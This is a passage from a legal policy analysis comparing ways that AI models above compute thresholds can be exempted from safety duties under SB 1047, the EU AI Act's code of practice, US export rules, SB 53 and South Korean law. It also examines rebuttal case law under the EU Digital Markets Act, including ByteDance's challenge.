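The bill protected a developer that made a good-faith error if the developer reported the error to the Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the full duties.

The 30 days ran from the end of training, regardless of when the developer discovered the error. If training ended on 1 March, the developer had to report by 31 March, even if it didn't find the problem until mid-April. The deadline was workable when a developer's forecast had been wrong, since it could test the finished model and see at once that it was stronger than planned. However, the bill required tests after training only for models that were not already exempt, so a developer that had claimed the exemption in advance had no express duty to run the tests that would have revealed its mistake in time.

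For later discoveries, the test was whether the exemption was "unreasonable", meaning that the developer had reached the wrong conclusion because it failed to take account of a reasonably foreseeable risk of harm or a reasonably foreseeable weakness in its testing. If the model was in fact harmless, the exemption was not unreasonable, even if the developer had been careless.

"Reasonably foreseeable" meant that someone else had identified the risk or weakness by the time the developer released the model. That could be another developer of a comparable model, NIST, the Division, or an independent standards or testing organisation that NIST or the Division had cited. Because the test applied at release, a developer could not rely on what it had known when it signed its certificate, perhaps a year earlier. The other developer did not need to have published its finding, so on a literal reading,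 a company could have lost its exemption because of a weakness that only a competitor knew about.

| What happens | Result under the 5 June text |
|---|---|
| The developer reports a good-faith error within 30 days of completing training and stops operating the model | It counts as having complied, and takes on the full duties before it operates the model again |
| The error comes to light later, and the developer ignored a risk that others had identified before release | The exemption never relieved the developer of its duties, and the Attorney General can sue |
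| The error comes to light later, but nobody had identified the risk before release | The exemption is not unreasonable, and the bill has no rule for ending it |
| The person who signed the certificate knew that it was false | That person can face prosecution for perjury |

A model that proved dangerous in an unforeseen way could therefore have remained exempt. The Attorney General might have argued that the exemption lasted only as long as the developer could provide reasonable assurance, because the bill defined the exemption in those terms. But a developer could have replied that the bill expressly addressed mistaken exemptions and made only the unreasonable ones ineffective. The European Commission's guidelines are clearer because they require a provider to notify the Commission again if the facts behind its acceptance change substantially.

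### Was the definition of hazardous capability circular?

A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to enable any of four kinds of harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that the model helped someone to make or use;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cost $500 million or more;
- damage on the same scale by a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a human, where it injured someone or stole or harmed property;
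- other grave threats of comparable severity.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported the bill, wanted the $500 million damage threshold removed. In comments that the Senate Judiciary Committee reprinted, it warned that testers would find the threshold extremely difficult to assess in advance.

Until 5 June, a capability was hazardous only if the harm would also be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model. The amendments changed "a covered model" to "a covered model that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". In the official online copy, the deleted and inserted words appear one after the other, which makes the change easy to miss.

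This change made the definitions circular, because a model's exemption depended on whether it had a hazardous capability, which in turn depended on which models were exempt. The drafters probably reasoned, sensibly, that since exempt models could circulate freely, a new model that could do no more than they could would add little danger. But the wording did not capture this reasoning cleanly.

The definition supports two opposite answers for a dangerous model, though not for a harmless one, which cannot enable the harms whatever it is compared with. Suppose only one model, M, can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

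- If M does not qualify for the exemption, the comparison is with a world without M. The weapon is much harder to make there, so M has a hazardous capability and does not qualify.
- If M does qualify, the comparison is with a world in which M is still available. The weapon is no harder to make there, so M has no hazardous capability and does qualify.

Both answers fit the text, so the definition was circular for exactly the models the bill was meant to control. I doubt this would have mattered much in court.

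A court would almost certainly have rejected the answer that let M exempt itself, because the bill called for a liberal reading to serve its purposes. The drafters could have solved the problem by requiring that each new model be compared only with models that were already exempt.

Even then, the standard could have weakened over time. Suppose an attack takes a skilled team 12 months to prepare, and each newly exempt model cuts the remaining time by 15 per cent. Each reduction might be too small to count as significant, but after five models the attack would take 12 × 0.85⁵, or about 5.3 months. The margin for safety would have slowed this process without stopping it, because developers would have measured the margin from a baseline that shifted with each exempt model. The wording before 5 June avoided the problem by comparing every model with a world that had no covered models.

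### What open-source developers and the bill's supporters wanted

The exemption mattered especially to developers of open models because exempt models were not subject to the shutdown duty, and a developer cannot shut down every copy of a model once other people have downloaded it. The AI Alliance, a group of technology developers and researchers that promotes open AI, opposed the bill in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The group predicted that few if any models would ever qualify for the exemption, but it asked the legislature to make the exemption feasible for responsible open-source developers rather than remove it.

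The AI Alliance gave two reasons for its prediction. The first was that a developer had to decide before training whether the exemption applied, which overlooked the option of qualifying after training. The second was much stronger. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or modified the model, and the Alliance argued that such changes could introduce almost anything.

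The bill did not make clear how much modification a developer had to consider. Its definition of post-training modification included additional training without limiting the amount. From 5 June, fine-tuning with more than 25 per cent of the original compute produced a separate model under the bill, but the exemption did not expressly use that limit. The developer of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations might therefore have had to consider up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations of training by someone else, or possibly more. Ruling out every dangerous result of that much training would have been very difficult.

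Other critics overstated what the exemption demanded. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* called the exemption the precautionary principle written into law and said it would make developers guarantee before training that nobody could misuse their models. The letter mentions the $100 million cost test, which was added to the bill on 5 June. By then, the bill expressly did not require certainty, and no developer had to claim the exemption.

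Wiener saw the threshold mainly as a reason to test. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that models above it would be larger than any yet trained, and that without testing nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation. On this view, it made sense for the bill to exempt models that passed the tests. In the statements that the Assembly committee printed, two sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, argued more broadly that the most powerful models needed safeguards, but did not discuss the exemption.

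### Why the Assembly committee removed it

The Assembly committee gave two reasons for abolishing the exemption. The first was that requiring developers to assess a model before it existed was confusing. The second was an objection it quoted from the California Chamber of Commerce, which argued that a developer had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until it had made the determination. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent companies from training frontier models altogether.

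The Senate Judiciary Committee had already rejected the same argument in April. It pointed out that the bill only required developers to decide whether they could make a positive safety determination. Those that could not could still train the model with the required protections in place. The committee expected that most developers would be unable to make the determination.

The Senate committee was right, and the Chamber's argument had become weaker by June, because the assessment before training was now voluntary and a developer could still qualify by testing the finished model. The Assembly committee did not mention this second way to qualify in its explanation. If the early assessment was the problem, the committee could have deleted it and kept the exemption for models that passed their tests.

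The committee also objected to the exemption on principle. It reasoned that the bill assumed models above a certain amount of compute were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. This is a fair objection to an exemption that a developer grants itself, but it is less convincing as an account of the threshold. Wiener had defended the threshold as the point where testing became prudent, which means a model could still pass the tests.

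The committee also acknowledged in its analysis that models trained with 10²⁶ operations might be completely harmless. It responded by letting the Frontier Model Division change the compute threshold starting in 2027. Such a change could have freed a whole class of models from the bill's requirements at once, but it would not have helped the developer of a single weak model above the threshold.

### Did removal raise costs without improving safety?

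Some supporters of the bill did not welcome the change. The argument against it is that if a model has no hazardous capability, protecting its weights against sophisticated attackers and preparing to shut it down cost money but do little for public safety. Developers well behind the frontier would have lost the most, because they could no longer avoid the duties by showing in advance that their model would be weaker than one already exempt.

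After removing the exemption, the committee rewrote the main duties in terms of an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. A developer could therefore still have argued that its model was too limited to pose much risk, using the same test results that would have supported an exemption. But it would also have needed a protocol, a shutdown capability, an annual certificate of compliance and, from 2028, a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

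The safety benefit of these duties depends on how often developers would have wrongly claimed the exemption. If every exempt model had been harmless, removing the exemption would have achieved very little. But the bill relied on the developer's own judgement, did not require tests after an advance claim, and had no clear way to end an exemption that was mistaken but reasonable. Some dangerous models could therefore have escaped the duties, and removing the exemption would have made them subject to those duties. The Future of Life Institute had made a related point about the safety protocols in the spring, arguing that large technology companies should not be "grading their own homework" and calling for independent audits.

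The committee could have fixed most of these weaknesses. It was already requiring outside audits, and it could have required an auditor to confirm an exemption before it took effect. That check, along with compulsory testing and a duty to report new evidence, would have kept the relief for harmless models at a much lower risk. The objection about cost is therefore a stronger argument against abolishing the exemption outright than for keeping it as it stood on 5 June.

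The committee's amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies and modified versions that the developer controlled, which removed one of the main reasons open-source developers needed an exemption. Developers were still responsible for the risks of modified versions, however, and the dispute over open models continued. On 8 August, seven weeks after the hearing, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill still needed significant improvement to avoid harming the open-source community.

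## In what other ways can a model over the line have its duties removed or reduced?

Lawmakers have also created ways to reduce or remove a model's duties without a dispute over its status. The most detailed is in the EU's voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. This option applies while a model keeps its systemic-risk status, so a provider can use it without contesting that status under Article 52.

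### Models that resemble one already assessed

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as independent experts. The chapter gives lighter treatment to a "similarly safe or safer" model, meaning one that adds no material risk compared with a reference model.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the idea with Anthropic's Claude models. In the example, a company trains Opus, the largest model, at the same time as the smaller Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can treat Sonnet as similar instead of assessing it from scratch.

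Providers make this comparison separately for each systemic risk. The chapter requires every signatory to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A small model could therefore count as similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks, perhaps because its provider gave it extra training in programming.

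The reference model has to meet these conditions:

- it came onto the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report;
- the provider knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet its own conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error, although the provider can disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The two models must also have no known differences, such as different safeguards, that would foreseeably make the new one materially riskier. Finally, the provider must leave a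 safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

The first condition for a reference model allows some models that nobody assessed under the code, such as an early 2025 model for which the provider never wrote a risk report. This is a limited concern, because a 2026 model that scores no higher than an early 2025 one is well behind the frontier. Its provider may have grounds to contest systemic-risk status altogether.

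### What the provider saves

A provider whose model qualifies for a risk does not need independent outside evaluators to test the model for that risk. After release, it does not have to give such evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning or the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report on the model and does not have to publish a summary of the report.

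A company releasing three models, each with the four specified risks, would need 12 outside evaluations under the full duties. If the two smaller models qualify for an exemption from these evaluations for every risk, the company would need only four. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so the exemption could save considerable time.

The provider must still do most of its own work. It must identify and analyse the risks, test the model with up-to-date methods, report serious incidents and update its report when something undermines its case for the model's safety. It also needs some of those test results to show that the model qualifies. It mainly avoids scrutiny by outsiders, who would be the most likely to notice that it had misjudged the resemblance.

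The provider decides whether a model qualifies, but has to justify the decision in its report to the AI Office. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version does not have to contain the justification, so the AI Office might first see the justification three weeks after release. The chapter does not require the AI Office's approval for the lighter treatment.

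### How close is this to California's comparison route?

The provision most similar to this rule is the limited duty exemption in SB 1047, which a developer could claim before training by comparing its planned model with a reference model.

| | SB 1047 before training (5 June 2024 text) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | A model outside the bill that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities, or any exempt model, including a competitor's | A model that the provider knows enough about, most easily its own |
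| Benchmark scores | Lower on every relevant benchmark | No higher on any, apart from minor gains that add no material risk |
| Model compared | A planned one | One that the provider has tested |
| Duties that fall away | Most of them | Outside evaluation and some reporting and publication |
| If the reference model turns out to be unsafe | No rule | Six months to find another reference model or take on the full duties |

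The difference in the benchmark rule matters because a model exactly as capable as its reference model has roughly an even chance of scoring lower on any one benchmark. With 20 independent benchmarks, its chance of scoring lower on all of them is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The code should let such a model qualify if the chance differences in score are small enough to count as negligible.

The code requires a provider to have "sufficient visibility" into its reference model. The chapter assumes a provider has this for its own models and for any other model on which it has all the information a full risk assessment would need, including the parameters. Few companies would give a rival that much information. A provider that knows less about a competitor's model could still try to use it as a reference, but it would have to justify this to the AI Office and leave a safety margin wide enough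 to cover what it did not know. The rule is therefore easier to use for a company with a family of models than for a newcomer with a single mid-ranking model, the kind of developer that stood to gain most from California's version.

The code also seems to prevent the gradual drift that was possible in California, where each exempt model could become the reference for the next. A reference model released since July 2025 must have gone through the full risk assessment. The chapter treats a similarly safe model as one for which the provider may have skipped or reduced parts of that assessment, so the natural reading is that a similarly safe model cannot serve as a reference model, though the code does not say so explicitly. Without this limit, a provider could disregard a minor gain in each new model until the gains added up to a major one.

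Under the six-month rule, Sonnet cannot keep its lighter treatment indefinitely if the provider discovers that Opus was more dangerous than it had thought. The California text also lacks this limit. Six months is a long time to leave a doubtful model on the market with reduced checks, although the provider must still update its report on Sonnet within a reasonable time if the discovery undermines its case for Sonnet's safety.

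The chapter also reduces the work for models that newer ones have overtaken, which Article 52 does not do for models above the threshold. The six-monthly updates apply only to a provider's most capable models on the market. An older model no longer needs them once its own provider has released enough better ones, regardless of what competitors have released.

### Raising the threshold for everyone

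Raising the threshold helps the providers of all models between the old and new lines, without requiring them to prove anything about their models. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty, but the Commission still has to judge when a change is necessary. The text it consolidated on 27 July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

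The Commission would make the change through a delegated act, a form of secondary law. Article 97, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, three months to object. Either can extend this by three more. If compute for the largest training runs grew 4.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for AI models since 2010, it would roughly double during a six-month wait. To keep pace, the threshold would have to rise tenfold about every 19 months.

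Calls for a higher threshold began before the duties applied. In a July 2025 statement, reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter said they had written it for only about five to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They wanted the Commission to use its existing tools, including updating the threshold and creating a "rapid and reliable" way for providers to contest the presumption. They also suggested that it could announce it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

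That last option would be the quickest, since it needs no change in the law. But a provider relying on it would still legally have the duties, and the Commission could change its priorities later.

At the end of that month, Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that the Commission would brief member states on its plans for the threshold in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. In February, MLex saw an internal list of the Commission's priorities for 2026, which included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although he expected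 tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

The same list gave low priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. LexisNexis cautions that this may not mean the work would have to wait until after 2026. Still, it would be awkward to raise the threshold without updating the criteria. Suppose the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, and an efficient provider had trained a frontier model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. If it did have them, it would keep its systemic-risk status, because Article 51(1)(a) depends on capabilities, but its provider would no longer have a clear compute threshold for when to notify. The Commission might have to find the model itself and designate it using criteria it had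 not updated.

Raising the threshold would be a good way to remove duties from old models that have fallen behind newer ones, but it can't distinguish a mediocre model from a dangerous one trained with the same compute.

In SB 1047, a power to change the compute threshold replaced the limited duty exemption, and it had the same limitation. The final bill moved that power from the Frontier Model Division to the Government Operations Agency and kept the condition that training must cost more than $100 million. The agency could have raised the threshold to exempt weaker models, but it could not have lowered it to cover models that cost less to train.

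### Letting open models move the line

The United States briefly had a rule designed to adjust automatically. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for export controls, restricted exports of advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). Closed models are those whose developers do not let the public download the weights. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the rule would have placed the first export controls on model weights.

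The AI Diffusion Rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight (publicly downloadable) model. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes the threshold as adjustable in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

Stopping a company from sending a model abroad achieves little if foreign users can already download a better one. Suppose a company has a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and another developer then releases the weights of a stronger model trained with 4 × 10²⁶. The first company's model would fall outside the controls, even though the company hadn't applied for this and the Bureau hadn't made a decision about that model.

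However, compute may not show which of two models is stronger, because training methods improve. A closed model from 2026 could outperform an open model from 2024 that used more compute. A test based on capabilities would avoid that problem, but someone would have to run the comparison, and the rule would be much less simple.

Under the rule, a foreign developer could also have loosened American export controls on every weaker closed model by releasing a powerful open one. Loosening them might have been the right response, since the open model could not be recalled, but the US government would not have chosen when to do it.

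Nobody learned how well the test worked, because the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule's rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*). According to Steptoe, the Bureau also decided not to enforce the rule while it completed the rescission.

The EU's code of practice keeps a similar test. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one whose parameters are publicly available for download. Here too, a thief would gain little by stealing the model, because a better one is free. The commitment covers protection against hackers, dishonest employees and a model that copies itself out of the company's systems.

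This exemption is looser than the rule on similarly safe models. It neither requires the provider to compare the models risk by risk nor specifies which tests to use. Suppose a closed model is worse than an open one at mathematics, programming and general reasoning, but was trained on detailed virology research that the open model's developer had removed from its own training data. Most people would call the closed model inferior overall, but someone trying to make a biological weapon might still prefer to steal it. A careful provider would compare the two models on each dangerous capability before relaxing its security, but the wording does not clearly require this.

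### Exempting a category or adding more conditions

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, proposed a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created a licensing system for advanced AI, with a fast-track exemption for systems that had a narrow purpose and posed no major security risk. Its examples included self-driving cars, fraud detection and recommendation engines.

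Such an exemption depends on a system's purpose, which its developer can explain far more easily than it can prove the absence of a dangerous capability. But the exemption doesn't help a mediocre chatbot, because a chatbot has no narrow purpose. In the EU, the definition of a general-purpose AI model already achieves much of what this exemption would, because it leaves out narrow models such as speech transcribers.

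South Korea reduces the need for exemptions by making compute only one of several conditions. The decree that implements its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the Act's safety duties. The duties apply only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

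These extra conditions resemble the two arguments that a provider can make under Article 52 of the EU Act. But in the EU, a provider that passes the compute threshold has to argue that the duties shouldn't apply, while in South Korea passing the threshold isn't enough to trigger them. South Korea's approach burdens developers of harmless models less, but it gives up some of the certainty that made compute attractive to lawmakers. A developer can calculate in advance whether it will pass 10²⁶ operations, but not whether the ministry will regard its technology as state of the art two years later.

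### State laws without an exit for a single model

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has no procedure for exempting individual models, even those a developer can show are harmless. The law covers foundation models (models designed for a wide range of tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended after passage to follow SB 53 closely, takes the same approach.

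SB 53 instead reduces duties for smaller companies. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize for the state their assessments of the risks from using models internally. A smaller developer of a model above the compute threshold must still publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents.

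Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue threshold spares the companies that could least afford the work, but revenue is a worse guide to danger than compute. A start-up with little revenue has the lighter duties even if its model is very capable, while a large company has the heavier ones even for a weak model that used a lot of compute. The EU's code also lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports, but still requires them to do the risk assessment.

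The lack of an exemption also matters less under SB 53 because its duties are lighter than those in SB 1047. A large developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. If tests show a model falls well below those thresholds, the framework may require few further precautions. The developer still has to publish and follow the framework, but it does not have to install the same safeguards on a weak model as on a strong one, which gives it some of the relief an exemption would provide.

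In California, changing the compute threshold requires a new law. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and recommend any updates to the legislature, but it cannot make those changes itself. This prevents a regulator under pressure from loosening the threshold, but it also makes updates slower than they can be under the European Commission's delegated acts.

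SB 53 lets developers comply with equivalent federal rules instead of the state's, but only for the duty to report critical safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated federal standard counts as complying with the state duty for as long as it meets that standard. If it fails to do so, it violates state law as well. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies, and developers then have to report under California's rules again.

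## What has happened under the EU Digital Markets Act, which uses the same kind of presumption?

No AI provider has yet publicly contested systemic-risk status, so the closest evidence of how the European Commission handles such claims comes from the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA. The DMA regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose online platforms many businesses need in order to reach customers. A company above certain size thresholds is presumed to be a gatekeeper, but it can rebut the presumption under Article 3(5), which is worded very similarly to Article 52(2) of the AI Act.

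A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market. It must provide a core platform service, such as a search engine, browser or social network, that is an important gateway between businesses and users. Its position must also be entrenched and durable, or likely to become so soon. None of these requirements contains a number, so the DMA presumes each of them from figures:

- **Significant impact:** EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service available in at least three member states.
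- **Important gateway:** at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- **Entrenched position:** those user numbers in each of the last three years.

### The two texts compared

| | DMA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the presumption | Turnover or market value, and user numbers | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| When the company argues | With its notification | With its notification |
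| What it must show | That "exceptionally", because of the circumstances in which the service operates, it does not meet the gatekeeper requirements | That "exceptionally", because of the model's specific characteristics, it presents no systemic risks |
| Source of the "manifestly" test | Article 3(5) itself | The Commission's guidelines |
| Step between acceptance and rejection | A market investigation | None |
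| Deadline for the first decision | 45 working days after complete information | None |
| Duties in the meantime | None until six months after designation | In force once the model meets the condition |

The most important difference is that the DMA lets the Commission open a market investigation under Article 17(3) to gather more evidence before deciding, if arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It can immediately reject arguments that do not. It has also accepted some claims without an investigation. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, pointed out in court that the Commission had described arguments in other cases as "clearly and comprehensively" showing that a service fell outside the requirements.

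The AI Act has no such intermediate step, so a test that opens an inquiry under the DMA must decide the provider's challenge under the AI Act. This could help a provider with a strong but incomplete case, because meeting the test would be enough to win. It could also hurt that provider, because the Commission may be reluctant to treat the test as met if it cannot investigate further. The Commission can ask an AI provider for more information, but Article 52 does not set out a separate stage for this.

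A company contesting gatekeeper status has no gatekeeper duties while it waits for a decision, so delay mainly harms the businesses and users the DMA protects. An AI provider, by contrast, has to comply while it waits, so much of the harm falls on the provider itself.

### The claims that succeeded and failed

In September 2023 the Commission accepted rebuttals for Alphabet's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's browser without an investigation. Lexxion's *Rebutting the gatekeeper status* cites Samsung's case as evidence that the Commission was willing from the start to make rebuttal a workable option.

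At the same time, the Commission opened four investigations. All four ended without a designation, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission closes market investigations on Microsoft's and Apple's services*. Pinsent Masons' *European Commission closes four Digital Markets Act investigations* dates the decisions to 12 February 2024, a little over five months after the investigations opened.

| Service | Date of decision | Result of the claim |
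|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser | September 2023 | Success without an investigation |
| TikTok | September 2023 | Failure |
| Meta's Messenger | September 2023 | Failure |
| Apple's iMessage; Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising | February 2024 | Success after an investigation |
| X Ads, TikTok Ads | May 2024 | Success without an investigation |
| X's social network | October 2024 | Success after an investigation |

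In the first round, seven of these nine services avoided designation, or 78 per cent. With the three successes later in 2024, the total is ten out of twelve, or 83 per cent. Meta also challenged the designation of its Marketplace service in court, and counting that as a third failure would lower the rate to 77 per cent. Every investigation in the table ended in the company's favour. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small* likewise notes that all the companies that reached this stage avoided designation for the services concerned.

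These rates make rebuttal look easier than it is, because companies choose which services to contest. Wolters Kluwer's *A game of hide and seek* reports that the Commission designated 22 services belonging to six companies in September 2023. Only seven of the 29 services above the thresholds, about a quarter, avoided designation.

The clearest common factor is that the service was much smaller than the market leader. According to Microsoft's figures, Bing accounted for 3.6 per cent of search engine activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search. Edge accounted for 5.8 per cent of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome. These services had enough users to meet the thresholds, but businesses could reach the same kind of customer through a far larger service.

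Wrongly accepting a rebuttal would also have had limited consequences in the first round. Six of the seven services belonged to Alphabet, Apple or Microsoft, which remained gatekeepers for other services. Only Samsung avoided gatekeeper status altogether. An AI provider with a single model above the threshold would be in Samsung's position, since a successful contest would release it from all its systemic-risk duties.

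### What "manifestly" requires

ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and argued that it should not be designated even if TikTok met the thresholds. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, ByteDance replied a week later, and the Commission designated it on 5 September. ByteDance then asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the decision.

In *Bytedance v Commission*, the General Court dismissed ByteDance's case on 17 July 2024 and, citing one of the DMA's recitals, put the burden of proof on the company. The Commission therefore did not have to investigate whether ByteDance's Asian businesses faced cultural or regulatory barriers in Europe, and ByteDance had to show that they did and that these barriers kept it from using its global resources there. The Court accepted that a company need not take "excessive or unrealistic steps" to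 rebut a presumption, but it expected ByteDance to describe its own services and how they fitted together.

ByteDance had argued that it only needed to raise doubts or offer prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that would support its point if unanswered. The Court set a higher standard, under which the company's arguments must call the presumption into question "with a high degree of plausibility" but do not have to disprove it conclusively. The Commission had asked for "convincing" evidence in one passage of its decision, and the Court said this would have been too strict if it had meant conclusive proof.

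Suppose a search engine has 50 million users in the EU. Its owner raises only a doubt by arguing that user numbers are sometimes misleading. If the owner shows that the service handles 4 per cent of searches and that its main rival is 25 times larger, it has probably met the standard. The owner does not have to prove that no business depends on the search engine.

This is more than the burden of production described earlier, because the company has to persuade the Commission as well as put evidence forward. But it only has to persuade the Commission that there is a strong challenge to the presumption. The Commission can then use the market investigation to decide whether the presumption is wrong.

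The standard applies to qualitative as well as quantitative evidence. ByteDance complained that the Commission had disregarded its qualitative evidence, and the Court agreed that such evidence is admissible if it relates directly to the presumptions. If only figures were admissible, the presumption of an entrenched position would be impossible to rebut, because the only factor the recital mentions for it is the number of years above the thresholds, which is nearly the same fact that creates the presumption.

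A company still cannot rebut the presumption with economic arguments that redefine the market or show that its conduct is efficient. Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling* reports that the Court also let the Commission disregard ByteDance's "additional" arguments, which concerned the DMA's policy aims rather than its thresholds.

### Why ByteDance lost

ByteDance argued that its market value came mainly from China and was weak evidence of its impact in Europe. The Court replied that a company can use wealth from anywhere in the world to strengthen its position in the EU. It also noted that TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold.

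ByteDance had a stronger argument about its EU turnover, which was below €7.5 billion. The Commission had dismissed this as irrelevant because ByteDance met the alternative test of market value. The Court held that the Commission was wrong, because low turnover could help rebut the presumption when combined with other arguments. But ByteDance's other arguments on this requirement had failed, so the error did not change the result.

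ByteDance's argument that users had alternatives failed because using several social networks is normal. About 82 per cent of TikTok users also used Instagram and 77 per cent also used Facebook, but more than 65 per cent of the users of each network in ByteDance's data also used two others. If such overlap were enough to rebut the presumption, hardly any social network could be a gatekeeper, although the DMA expressly covers social networks. ByteDance had also given no evidence of how intensively people used each service.

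The Court used the same reasoning to reject the claim that TikTok was relatively small. TikTok had reached about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram within a few years, so it was not comparable to Bing or Edge. ByteDance told the Court that TikTok had only 5 to 10 per cent of the combined users of nine platforms. The Court refused to consider this comparison because ByteDance had not given it to the Commission, and companies must file their arguments with the notification. The Court also found the comparison flawed because it included services of a different kind, such as YouTube.

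ByteDance also presented itself as a challenger to Meta and Alphabet, whose Reels and Shorts imitated TikTok. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2024), the General Court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018. But TikTok had since strengthened its position despite competition from Reels and Shorts, so its growth counted against it.

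### The appeal

ByteDance appealed on 26 September 2024, according to Agence Europe's *TikTok goes to Court of Justice of EU*. At the hearing on 12 May 2026, it argued that it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). It also warned that the presumptions were catching fast-growing challengers along with entrenched companies. The Commission answered that TikTok's rapid growth was why the law should apply before the company became untouchable, according to Courthouse News.

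Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended on 15 October 2026 that it dismiss the appeal. At the Court's request, he addressed only some of ByteDance's arguments. His opinion does not bind the judges, but they follow such opinions in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. The newspaper expected a ruling in the following months.

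*The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026), a critical analysis by a competition law scholar, reports that Biondi kept the General Court's "high degree of plausibility" standard of proof and described it as requiring arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". He also concluded that the Commission must open a market investigation before rejecting arguments that meet this standard, although Article 3(5) provides only that it "may" open one. If the judges agree, a company that meets the standard will have a right to an investigation before the Commission can reject its arguments.

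Schrepel objects that the standard has almost no precedent. In a collection of 1,061 EU judgments, he found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance ruling. He also contrasts the DMA with ordinary competition law, where the authority has the burden of proof and companies can submit new evidence in court. Verfassungsblog (2024) describes the reversed burden and the high standard as limits on a company's rights of defence.

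The successful claims suggest that rebuttal is possible in practice, at least for services far behind the leader, although Lexxion worried that the high standard could make it more theoretical than practical. Rebuttal is harder for a company in the middle, such as Meta with Messenger. According to the law firm De Bandt, the General Court rejected Meta's attempt to rebut the presumption and let the Commission count all Messenger users, including those who also used Facebook.

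### Does the standard transfer to the AI Act?

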